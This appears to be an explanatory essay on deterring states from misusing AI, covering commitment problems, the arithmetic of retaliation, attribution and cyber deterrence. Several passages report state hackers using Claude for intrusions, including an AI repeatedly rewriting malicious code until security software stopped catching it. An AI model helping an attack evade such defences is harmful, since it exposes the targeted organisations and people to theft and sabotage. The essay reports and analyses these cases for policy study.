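# Deterring State Misuse of AI and the Commitment Problem in Preventive Action

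## What is being deterred, and what is preventive action?

Deterrence means discouraging another state from an act by convincing it that acting would leave it worse off than holding back. Governments have long relied on it against invasion and nuclear attack, and some analysts hope it can also keep states from using artificial intelligence (AI) against one another. A second problem is that a state watching a rival's AI programme grow may decide to attack while it still can, because the rival will have less reason to keep today's promises once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it. The two problems are connected because a state's deterrent threats can look to its rival like preparation for an attack.

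### Punishment, denial and the promise inside a threat

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to retaliate against whoever commits it. Defense Priorities (2025), a think tank in Washington, gives sanctions and airstrikes as examples, and notes that a state can make such a threat even when it cannot block the act. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. A government can do this without threatening anybody, by repairing flaws in its software, spreading its computers over many sites and keeping good backups.

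Denial works badly where attacks take few resources. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, notes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that an attack with poor odds is still worth trying if it takes almost nothing to attempt. An army that fails to storm a fortified border loses soldiers and tanks, whereas a hacker who fails to get into one network can try the next. The defender also has to pay for denial in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Punishment costs less up front, but it depends on the victim deciding to retaliate, which it may not want to do when the time comes.

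For punishment to deter, the target must also be able to escape it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that the prospect of pain changes a decision only if the victim believes that complying will spare him. In the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, he gave the example of a man with a gun. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the unspoken addition "And if you stop I won't." A state that expects the same sanctions or bombs whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

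Such promises are hard to make. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, argues in his 2025 book *The Art of Coercion* that states face an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the accompanying promise less so. The target may suspect that the threatener will make further demands, that some third country will punish it anyway, or that complying will reveal secrets and invite new threats. In the 1990s Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes and admitted inspectors, but its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or without them, and he stopped complying. Libya did accept a bargain over its nuclear programme in 2003, after British and American negotiators had worked hard to reassure Muammar Qaddafi, and eight years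 later British and American aircraft helped to overthrow him. Pauly's cases, which also include South Africa and Iran, all involve countries much weaker than the United States, so they are a poor guide to how often threats between great powers fail, but the difficulty of making a believable promise does not depend on the size of the country.

### Prevention and preemption

The promise matters most when the threatened punishment is an attack. Schelling observed that a state has more reason to strike first, and quickly, if it thinks its enemy will strike anyway. A preemptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967. Egypt had moved troops into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and Israel, expecting war within days, destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.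 Historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack, but whether an attack is preemptive depends on what the attacker believes.

Preventive action is force, sabotage or economic denial that a state uses now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. For example, on 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun to operate. Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack, but Israel's government feared what the reactor might let Iraq do years later.

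Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal, while a preventive one usually is not. The two also differ in how much time a government has. A government that expects missiles tomorrow has hours to decide. One that fears a rival's strength in five years has time to try diplomacy, build defences or find out whether the fear is justified, though it could also talk itself into an avoidable war.

Definitions of "preventive" action vary in scope. Mueller includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination alongside armed force, but excludes the tools of normal peaceful competition. A wider definition includes economic denial, such as cutting a rival off from advanced chips, because it serves the same purpose without force. The wider definition suits AI because a shortage of chips might slow a programme as much as bombing would.

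### What counts as misuse

A state misuses AI, in the broad sense, when its government or a group working for it uses AI to harm another country or its people. The clearest examples so far are intrusions into computer networks. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the Russian state hacking group Midnight Blizzard used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, according to Kravchenko in *Anthropic exposed Russian cyberspies who used its AI to attack Ukraine*. The hackers took hundreds of gigabytes of data, including a drone's machine-vision software. Whenever a security program caught their malicious code, the AI worked out why, rewrote the code and tried again until it got through. The group also broke into a government agency in North Africa and stole identity data on 300,000 citizens, according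 to TechCentral.ie's *Russian hackers used Claude AI to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine*. Chinese and North Korean hackers also use AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks, according to Google research reported by DiMolfetta (2026) in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*.

The line between intrusion and sabotage is unclear, because the access that lets a spy copy files may also let a saboteur shut machines down. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* reports that groups with links to Iran have used AI to research electricity infrastructure. A saboteur would want this sort of knowledge, though gathering it is not yet sabotage.

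Influence campaigns are another kind of misuse. The same Iranian-linked groups produced political posts for accounts posing as ordinary people in Britain, and pro-Russia campaigns have reportedly cloned voices to impersonate journalists, according to CircleID's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Growing, Google Warns*. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist and another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks it fanciful that AI could persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted. He expects more distrust and division instead, which might be enough for a hostile government.

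A state might also use AI to help it make biological or chemical weapons. Fearon worries about this somewhat less than about individuals and small groups doing the same. A state that releases a pathogen has to protect its own population from it and can expect retaliation in kind, and arms control treaties already cover such weapons. He grants that AI might one day design a pathogen that harms only chosen groups of people, but suspects that human genetic variation would make this difficult. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists how far AI lowers the cost of such weapons as one of several open technical questions that bear on deterrence.

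Lastly, a state could use AI to coerce others, demanding territory or obedience under threat of AI-run cyberattacks or weapons that AI helped design. This is still mostly hypothetical. Fearon expects such threats to achieve little against a country with nuclear weapons, which can respond to any sufficiently serious threat by raising the risk of nuclear war, an option that other countries lack.

These acts differ greatly in seriousness. Most governments spy, and few would go to war over stolen email, so a government can condemn all these acts as misuse but cannot credibly threaten the same penalty for each.

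### How capable is the AI in question?

Much of the fear concerns AI systems more capable than those hackers use today. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Definitions vary, and Mueller also requires the system to be able to improve itself and create new applications on its own, because forecasts of explosive growth and transformed armies depend on that ability. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

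A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that, against a nuclear-armed rival, the holder would have to reduce the damage it expected from retaliation to something short of disaster. They doubt that AI will make this possible, but add that a rival government might fear it anyway, and that a government that fears for its country's survival may accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. A preventive attack could therefore happen even if such an advantage is impossible, as long as someone with the means to attack believes it is possible.

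As of early December 2026, AI can do much of the work of a cyberattack and has done all of it in at least one case. In November, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack, using a system that worked fast but left noisy traces (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Speaking Russian does not mean they worked for the Russian state. American officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use (Khaleej Times, 2026, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*). Beijing denies allegations of this kind. In the same week, the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate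 and widespread one. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, warned against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. Mueller's definition of AGI includes this ability to self-improve.

### Three things a threat may aim to stop

People who argue about deterrence and AI often have different acts in mind. One government may want to deter a harmful *use* of AI, such as an attack on its power grid. It threatens to punish only that use and leaves the other state free to build whatever AI it likes. This comes closest to ordinary deterrence, because the government announces the penalty and waits, and the other state complies by refraining from the prohibited use.

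Stopping a harmful use that has already begun is closer to what Schelling called compellence, a threat meant to make someone act instead of refrain. The threatener usually has to start the punishment and keep it up until the other side gives in, so it must choose one it can bear for that long. AI-assisted spying is already under way, so a government that wants to end it has a harder task than one that wants to prevent the first release of an AI-designed pathogen.

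Another government may want to stop a rival from *building* a dangerous capability, before anyone has used it. This is the aim of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Companies in the United States and China are already developing advanced AI, so such a threat is also partly compellence and faces the difficulties Schelling described. The threatening state has to set a deadline and define what counts as stopping, since a rival could give up its largest models and continue the research behind them. The rival must also keep complying for years, which in Schelling's view requires a pledge, a hostage or a threat that can be repeated. Finally, the threatening state has to promise not to use the pause to pull ahead, and that promise is unusually hard to believe.

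A government may want to stop a rival from *attacking* its AI programme. The rival could strike laboratories, chip factories, data centres or power lines, corrupt the models, or target the researchers. Mueller sorts the possible responses into protecting the programme, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival that it will not come to harm if it refrains from attacking. Reassurance matters because leaders compare an attack with what they expect to happen otherwise. Japan's leaders launched a disastrous war in 1941 because the alternative looked desperate to them, and Mueller thinks it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in AI might feel something similar. He also allows that China may have no wish to attack, and may prefer to let American companies lead while its spies copy the results. Threatening to retaliate for the bombing of a data centre would not deter that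 espionage.

Confusing these aims leads to mistakes, because the same raid on a data centre can be either the penalty or the offence. A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's programme sees the raid as deterrence. The rival, which has not yet harmed anyone, sees it as a preventive attack and threatens to retaliate. If that counter-threat works, the threat of sabotage fails. Measures that serve one aim can also undermine another. Spreading computers over many sites protects them from attack, but it weakens any arrangement in which each side stays calm because it could cripple the other's programme. Evidence about one aim may not apply to another, either. States have mostly refrained from wrecking each other's power grids, but that is weak evidence about whether any of them would give up a research programme under threat.

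## Can the threat of retaliation stop a state from using AI to do harm?

Whether the threat of retaliation deters an AI-run attack on a power grid depends on how large the penalty is and how much more likely the attacker is to suffer it with an attack than without one. Game theorists express this in a short formula, and most of the difficulties in deterring AI misuse involve one or another of its terms.

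### The deterrence calculation

Suppose a state would gain G from misusing AI and would lose P if the victim punished it. The victim identifies the attacker with probability q. If it does, it retaliates with probability r, since it may decide that the matter is not worth a fight. The attacker therefore faces punishment with probability q × r, and its average net gain is G − P × q × r.

A state that holds back gains nothing, but it may still suffer. The victim might mistake a technical fault for an attack, or blame the state out of habit. If f is the chance that the victim punishes the state even though it is innocent, holding back costs P × f on average. The threat works when attacking is the worse choice, which is when

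P × (q × r − f) > G

The threat of retaliation deters a state only to the extent that attacking raises its risk of being punished. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, derived a condition of this kind from a game between one defender and several possible attackers, with the size of the punishment set to 1.

To see how the formula behaves, let the gain be 10, the punishment 100 and the chance of retaliation 0.3. The units are arbitrary.

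| Chance of identification (q) | Chance of punishment if innocent (f) | Expected extra cost of attacking | Does the threat deter a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 × (0.15 − 0) = 15 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0 | 100 × (0.09 − 0) = 9 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 × (0.15 − 0.1) = 5 | No |

With no false accusations, the threat works only if q is above one third, so it falls just short when q drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Raising f to 0.1 with q still at 0.5 weakens the threat more, because a state may then be punished even if it doesn't attack. The victim would have to more than double the punishment to restore deterrence. If r also fell to 0.2, the state would face a 10% risk of punishment whether or not it attacked, and no penalty would deter it. Saddam Hussein was in roughly this position when he concluded that the sanctions on Iraq would continue whether or not he complied.

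False accusations weaken the threat this much only if q stays at 0.5. q has to include every way a guilty state might be blamed, including lucky guesses and old grudges. If a victim that accuses the innocent also catches more of the guilty, q rises along with f and the threat loses less of its force. The numbers also have to be the attacker's own estimates, so a victim that can trace most attacks but keeps this secret will punish more often without deterring any better.

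The formula treats q and r as fixed, but in the game that Baliga and colleagues analyse, both depend on what the other players do. The defender sees an imperfect clue, estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty, and retaliates only if that likelihood justifies the risk of hitting the wrong country. If North Korea hacks more often, investigators will more readily blame it for the next attack and suspect Russia less, so Russia can attack at less risk. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence did something like this in 2018, when it routed an attack on the Winter Olympics in South Korea through North Korean internet addresses.

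A government therefore cannot deter its rivals one at a time. Wolitzky told MIT News that if a government retaliated against Russia and China after every cyberattack, North Korea and Iran could attack without being punished. This policy might not even deter Russia and China, which would have less reason to hold back if they expected to be blamed either way.

Getting better at identifying attackers does not always strengthen deterrence, either. Baliga and colleagues find that deterrence improves when the defender has fewer false alarms, but can weaken when the defender pursues too much certainty. Once investigators can sometimes offer near-proof, a government that used to retaliate on strong suspicion may start to hold back whenever it lacks that proof, so more attackers go unpunished. The defender can avoid this by committing to a policy in advance, though the best policy may be to retaliate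 less than the defender would like after attacks whose origin is especially unclear.

### Making a threat believable

Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who knew the culprit would want to retaliate, but in practice it may not. Schelling, who worked on this problem, thought that some threats are believed without any effort. When Churchill said that Britain would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had first redone the calculations. Britain's declaration of war over Poland was a policy decision, and a government has to work to convince others beforehand that it will make such a decision. If a government knew whom to blame, few would doubt that it would respond to an AI-designed pathogen that killed thousands of its own citizens, much as it would to an invasion. A cyberattack on an ally's banks is more like the Polish case, because the government would have to persuade others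 in advance that it would retaliate.

Schelling's main remedy was for a government to give up the choice of backing down. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, and its enemy can see that. In the 1950s the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island close to the Communist mainland. They could hardly have left under fire, so an attack would have meant a battle, probably one that drew in the United States. Governments have few ways to commit themselves like this in cyberspace. *Beyond Denial* (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025), a report from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, suggests treaties and domestic laws, which publicly bind a state to enforce its own rules. A law that imposed sanctions automatically would take some of the decision away from the president, but presidents tend to ask for exemptions, and legislators can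 write them into the law.

A leader can also cultivate a reputation for being rash. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling granted that such displays can work but doubted that a government with a responsible foreign policy could keep one up for long.

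A bigger penalty may not make up for doubtful resolve, because the victim may be less willing to impose it. In the example above, doubling the punishment from 100 to 200 adds no deterrence if it also halves the chance that the victim will follow through. Schelling made the same point about tanks facing a riot, which may frighten no one because the threat is too extreme to be credible. But he also allowed that if the other side believes a wildly disproportionate threat, the threatener never has to carry it out, so it hardly matters how much doing so would have hurt.

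In Baliga and colleagues' model, a defender always gains from acquiring a more destructive means of retaliation than it had before, but a milder one can undermine deterrence because the defender may use it when it would otherwise have hit harder. This is a problem for governments, which have mostly responded to hacking by adding mild measures such as sanctions and indictments. But the result depends on the defender having been willing to use the harsher weapon. Where nobody expects a state to answer data theft with bombing, a sanction is probably better than nothing.

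### Where to draw the line

A government can announce in advance which acts it will punish or leave its rivals to guess. Most have preferred to be vague. About three dozen countries have published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations, but they have generally avoided saying which operations they would treat as an armed attack. NATO decides case by case whether a cyberattack is grounds for collective defence. Some officials argue that this uncertainty helps, because a cautious attacker will avoid acts that might provoke retaliation. Siebens and Pytlak think it encourages rivals to go a little further each time until somebody reacts.

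An explicit line also has drawbacks. Rivals learn what they can get away with, and the government has to act when it might rather not. In 2012 Barack Obama warned that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. When the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin the following year, he called off air strikes in return for a deal in which Syria surrendered its declared stockpile. The threat had some effect, but Syrian forces were using chemical weapons again within a few years.

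Wherever a government draws a red line, its rivals will look for a way round it. The political scientists Altman and Miller studied red lines against nuclear programmes, such as bans on enriching uranium or testing a bomb, and argue that each has weaknesses that let a state advance its programme while limiting the punishment. Red lines for AI would have similar weaknesses. A ban on "AI-enabled attacks" would be close to useless, because the victim often cannot tell whether the intruder was a program or a human, and the attacker could always claim it was a human. It is easier to see when a state has crossed a line based on harm, such as deaths in hospitals or a regional blackout, but such a line leaves the attacker free to break into a hospital's computers and wait.

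A government can also use a red line to establish in advance whom it will hold responsible for an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack, so Moscow could not avoid responsibility by blaming Cuba. He promised a "full retaliatory response", although his administration's policy was to keep its responses proportionate. Schelling thought the threat might have been unwise to carry out, but not entirely incredible. A government worried about hackers who work indirectly for a foreign state could similarly announce that it would hold the state responsible for whatever they do with its support. It would have to be fairly sure which hackers have that support.

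### Acts below the threshold of war

Schelling compared the erosion of a commitment to a child who has been told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming out of sight without ever having clearly disobeyed. States erode each other's commitments in the same way, through steps that are each too small to be worth a war. They send "volunteers", overfly a border or stop a convoy, and call it an accident if anyone objects.

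Cyber operations suit this tactic well because an intruder can finely adjust the damage and deny involvement. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues raises the same difficulty for attacks on AI programmes, where threats of punishment are least credible if the attack is limited or deniable. Siebens and Pytlak point out that the vast majority of malicious acts online fall far short of an armed attack, as their perpetrators intend. They add that governments go easy on foreign spies partly because they do not want their own spies treated harshly.

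Misuse that brings a small gain can be hard to deter. A small expected penalty would outweigh the gain, but the penalty a victim is willing to impose is smaller too. Suppose a data theft is worth 1 to the thief and the victim would respond with sanctions that cost the thief 5. With q at 0.5 and r at 0.3, the thief expects to lose 0.75, which is less than it gains, so it steals. It can repeat the theft every week, and AI makes this cheaper by doing work that used to need skilled people. Some governments have begun to judge whole campaigns instead of single incidents. This may help, because a penalty that looks excessive for one theft may be reasonable for a campaign of fifty.

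The American record fits this pattern. After Donald Trump ordered a review of cyber deterrence in 2017, officials set two goals: to keep the United States free of cyberattacks serious enough to count as a use of force, and to achieve a lasting reduction in destructive and disruptive activity below that level. Serious attacks have remained rare, while lesser ones are constant. Siebens and Pytlak see this as a possible sign that attackers fear the consequences of going too far, but serious attacks would also be rare if few states had any reason to launch them.

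### The precedent of chemical and biological weapons

Optimists about deterring AI misuse can point to poison gas. Germany and Britain both had gas when the Second World War began and built up large stocks, but they never used it on each other's troops or cities. The simplest explanation is that each feared the other would retaliate in kind. Twentieth-century uses of gas after 1918 support this explanation. When Italy used it in Ethiopia, Japan in China, and Iraq against Iran in the 1980s, the victim could not retaliate with gas, at least at first.

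Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why Germany and Britain did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. In the First World War both sides could retaliate with gas, yet both kept using it for more than three years. By 1939 many officers thought gas a clumsy weapon that depended on the wind and slowed their own advance, and good masks had made it less effective. Many people also found gas repugnant, and that revulsion had led to a legal ban on its use in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. These explanations are hard to separate because each gives a reason for Germany and Britain to hold back.

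Biological weapons fit the theory of mutual deterrence less well. The United States gave up its own in 1969 and relied on other forces to deter an attack. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme. It did not use these weapons in war, even though the United States could no longer have retaliated with biological weapons. American nuclear weapons may have deterred it, or it may have seen little use for a weapon that could spread back to its own people.

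The nearest AI equivalent of poison gas is a pathogen or poison that AI helped to design. A state considering using one would face much the same risks as before, including nuclear retaliation, so AI mainly changes how many states could make such a weapon. AI-run cyberattacks are less like gas. Enemies can easily keep a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, because any soldier can tell some gas from none. Hacking has no such natural boundary, since states already hack each other every day and the same intrusion can serve for spying or sabotage.

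Chemical and cyber weapons also differ in what each side knows about the other's arsenal. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but German officials wrongly believed that the Allies had them too, and this helped to restrain Germany. The belief was plausible because everyone knew that the Allies had a chemical industry and stocks of older gases. A country could reveal a chemical stockpile to its enemies and lose little, but it would lose more by revealing most cyber weapons.

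### Why a cyber weapon makes a poor threat

A cyber weapon usually depends on a flaw that the target does not know about, and it stops working if the target finds and repairs the flaw. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that this makes such weapons difficult to use for deterrence, because a state will struggle to prove that it has one without losing it. A threat detailed enough to convince the target also gives it enough information to patch its systems, while a threat without that detail sounds like a bluff.

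Unlike cyber weapons, nuclear weapons can be displayed without becoming much less effective. The Soviet Union drove its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign officers and let American satellites photograph its bases. This gave away little, because knowing about a missile does not help much in stopping it, and a single one that gets through can destroy a city. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are better for "winning" than for "warning", because a state cannot safely reveal its cyber strength. They call this the cyber commitment problem, which differs from the commitment problem that drives preventive war.

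Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. On the grey market, a flaw unknown to the software's maker can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars but is worth almost nothing once it becomes public.

Gartzke and Lindsay allow for several exceptions. A state may earn a general reputation for skill, as the United States probably did when Stuxnet became public and when Edward Snowden leaked the National Security Agency's secrets, although American officials regarded both as disasters. Some weapons also keep working for a time after they are disclosed, for example if the attacker has hidden them in hardware the victim cannot quickly reach. Criminals who lock up a company's files make credible threats every day, because they have already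 done the damage and demand less than the repairs would cost.

A state can do something similar by breaking into a rival's infrastructure in advance and staying there. Siebens and Pytlak suggest that Volt Typhoon, a China-linked group that broke into critical American systems, may have been meant to discourage the United States from helping Taiwan in a war. If so, its discovery both helped and hurt that aim, because American leaders learned what China might do to them and their engineers learned where to start looking for the intrusions.

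A threat might also deter without proof that the defender can carry it out. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can send only unreliable signals about its ability to retaliate, and finds that the signals deter attacks in some equilibria. For example, if an attacker would put the chance of retaliation at 0.6 for a proven weapon, and thinks there is an even chance that the weapon exists, it will act as though r were 0.3, which was enough to deter it in the example above when q was 0.5. However, the model shows only that this outcome is possible. Any state can claim to have secret weapons, and such claims become less credible as more states make them.

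AI could change this in either direction. Systems that find and repair flaws quickly would shorten the life of any weapon that a state revealed. But if AI found new flaws just as quickly, the state could replace lost weapons more easily, and it might then demonstrate its ability to produce weapons without revealing the ones it plans to use. For instance, it could publish a series of serious flaws in widely used software, along with the fixes. A rival would learn that the state is good at finding flaws, but not which flaws to patch to protect itself from the weapons held back.

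For now, a government that wants its threats to be believed has good reason to threaten sanctions or air strikes, which, unlike cyberattacks, still work after the target hears about them. The United States has long reserved the right to respond to a cyberattack by any means it chooses, and Gartzke and Lindsay read this as an attempt to use military power to make its threats more credible. They think the policy limits how far attackers dare to go but has no effect on the small intrusions that make up most hostile cyber activity.

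Retaliating against a rival's nuclear command system is especially dangerous. If a state secretly hacked and disabled part of the system, the rival might keep making nuclear threats in a crisis without realising that it could no longer carry them out, while the hacking state would feel free to defy them. If the rival did find out, it might fear losing the rest of its arsenal. Schneider (2026) notes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for striking first when its leaders judge that an attack on important strategic targets is coming.

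### The dispute over cyber deterrence

Many defence specialists have given up on deterring cyberattacks. The leading alternative is persistent engagement, the idea that states are in constant contact in cyberspace and should continuously contest each other's operations instead of setting red lines and waiting for rivals to cross them. US Cyber Command adopted it in 2018. Two of its advocates, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, call the result an "agreed competition", in which states tacitly accept vigorous hacking as long as it stays short of armed conflict. On this view, a defender does better to watch its rivals' networks, disrupt their operations and repair its own systems than to make threats that nobody believes.

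Schneider describes scholars who have studied past cyber operations and found little evidence that these lead to wider conflict. They suggest that people react less emotionally to a hack than to a bomb, that hacking gives governments more room to bargain, and that civilian and military networks are too entangled for anyone to attack freely. If they are right, constant low-level conflict may be safer than it looks, but deterrence is also harder, because an attacker who has seen many victims react mildly will expect the next one to do the same. Schneider notes that the same reasoning might extend to nuclear weapons, but that most studies conclude that cyber operations make nuclear use more likely. She also thinks that far too much of this literature rests on unfounded assumptions.

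Siebens and Pytlak defend deterrence. They accept that competition will continue and compare deterrence to policing, which limits crime without abolishing it. They doubt that strong defences alone will discourage attackers, because an intruder often learns something from a failed attempt that is useful in the next one. They want governments to say which acts they will punish, agree on standards of evidence, and then impose penalties together and consistently. They also raise an objection to persistent engagement that matters for preventive war. The access a state needs to disrupt an attack before it starts is often indistinguishable from the access it needs to launch one, so a rival who discovers it has reason to fear an attack.

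Microsoft, which would benefit if governments did more to punish hackers, paid for the Stimson report, but the report is open about the weaknesses in its case. It acknowledges that the countries named in public accusations do not appear to have changed their behaviour much, and that policymakers often judge that the benefits of serious penalties do not justify the drawbacks. It attributes this reluctance to a lack of political resolve, but the reluctance could equally be sensible. If punishing a theft does the victim more harm than the theft did, and does not prevent the next one, a government is right to let it go. More resolve would not change that, but penalties that did less harm to the victim might, as might an alliance that shared the burden.

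The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Siebens and Pytlak say a deterrence strategy would be unnecessary if the present level of hacking were tolerable, and they would leave much of the agreed competition in place. Advocates of persistent engagement rely on something to keep that competition from turning into war, and fear of retaliation is the obvious candidate. The camps differ mainly over how much of the harm short of war a government could prevent by threatening to punish it.

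Persistent engagement also depends on repetition. States learn what their rivals will tolerate through thousands of small incidents, none of which does lasting harm, and adjust as they go. This may work for AI-assisted spying, but it offers little protection against an engineered pathogen or an attack that shuts down a country's power for weeks, because the first incident would already be a disaster. To deter those attacks, a government still has to rely on a threat made in advance, backed by weapons it can reveal without making them less effective.

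## Can an AI-enabled attack be traced, and has punishment followed?

Attribution means establishing which state is responsible for an attack. In *Deterrence Through AI-Enabled Detection and Attribution*, Lynch and Morrison (2023) point out that a government can defend itself without knowing who is attacking it, but must know who the attacker is to punish it. In the deterrence formula, attribution determines q, the chance that the victim identifies a guilty state, and much of f, the chance that it punishes an innocent one.

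### How investigators identify an attacker

Investigators usually start by comparing technical traces, such as the intruder's internet addresses, leftover code and working hours, with those from earlier attacks. A skilled attacker can hide or fake most of these. David Blagden (2020) notes in *Deterring Cyber Coercion* that a hacker can route an attack through computers in several countries or hijack a stranger's phone. If investigators find the right computer, they still have to work out who was using it and who gave that person orders.

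Spies can sometimes answer those last questions. In 2014 Dutch intelligence officers broke into the network of the Russian group now known as Midnight Blizzard and used a security camera to watch its hackers come and go. Few governments get evidence this good, and those that do can rarely publish it, because the hackers would then learn how they were being watched and put a stop to it.

Analysts also ask who stood to gain. When Russian hackers attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, they left evidence pointing to North Korea. But North Korea had little apparent motive, since it was sending athletes to the Games as its relations with the South improved, whereas Russia's team was banned for doping. Researchers then found that the attackers had forged part of the code to make it look North Korean. American officials privately blamed Russia within weeks, but prosecutors did not charge anyone until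 October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack.

### Who has to be convinced

How long attribution takes depends partly on who has to accept it. A president can order a covert response once his own advisers are confident about who was responsible. A prosecutor has to persuade a court, and a government that wants joint sanctions has to persuade allies who may not have seen the secret evidence.

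In October 2026, the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Days later a South Korean official said Seoul had not begun to discuss sanctions because the circumstances were not yet fully established, according to *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (The Korea Times, 2026). The US State Department did not say whether it had shared its findings with Seoul.

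The proof a government needs also depends on what it plans to do. It needs stronger proof for an air strike, which can't be undone, than a company needs to freeze an account, which it can unfreeze the next day if it was wrong.

### Inferring the culprit from its interests

Blagden thinks governments worry too much about proving who attacked them. A state that attacks to change another's behaviour has to make clear what change it wants, which reveals something it values. The victim can threaten that interest without knowing which state attacked. If an unidentified NATO member launched a cyberattack on Russia, Russia could retaliate against an interest that all the members share, which would hurt the attacker too.

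This would give allies a reason to restrain one another, but it would also punish the innocent, which weakens the threat. If a NATO member thinks there is an even chance that one of its allies will attack Russia anyway, holding back spares it punishment only half the time, so the threat deters that member half as much.

Blagden's main example is the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges. When it came to light in 2010, the plausible culprits were Israel, the United States and their allies, all of which wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme. Iran seems to have retaliated against several of them, using cyberattacks against American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012, and armed groups it backs against Israel. Journalists later traced Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, so Iran's guess was largely right, but nobody has shown that Saudi Arabia took part. The retaliation did not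 prevent further sabotage of Iran's nuclear sites. Blagden attributes Iran's failure to deter such attacks to its military weakness, not to doubt about who was responsible.

Estonia had fewer suspects in 2007, when hackers overwhelmed the websites of its government, banks and newspapers after it moved a Soviet war memorial. Blagden concedes that it is hard to tell whether the Russian state or sympathetic hackers were responsible, but thinks the interests at stake were clear either way. The difference mattered to Estonia because it could not easily have justified punishing Russia for an attack by private hackers. It convicted only one person, a local student, who paid a fine.

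A third country might also stage an attack to set two of its enemies against each other. Blagden suggests that the framed state could prove its innocence by giving up whatever it gained from the attack. This might work if it gained territory or a policy concession, but it would help less after sabotage or spying. If Saudi Arabia had been framed for sabotaging Iran's centrifuges, it could hardly have repaired them, and no state can prove that it doesn't have a copy of a stolen file.

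Motive is even harder to determine in two cases from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In one, Chinese-speaking hackers, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan province, used Claude against about fifty organisations. They scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and South-East Asia, and ran thirteen AI agents that collected public material from sources such as American military websites. This looks like work for the Chinese state, but the hackers concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. They may have been working for the government or building a portfolio to show an employer.

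In the other case, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The agency took different political sides for different audiences, depending on who was paying, so the articles suggested several contradictory motives for the client. Some of the activity suggested a client with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were and found no evidence that any government directed the work.

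Blagden excludes attacks made purely for money and accepts that his argument covers spying only once somebody uses the stolen information to coerce. The argument is most convincing for attacks that come with a demand, but most known state misuse of AI has been spying or theft.

### China: a spying campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to try to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful.

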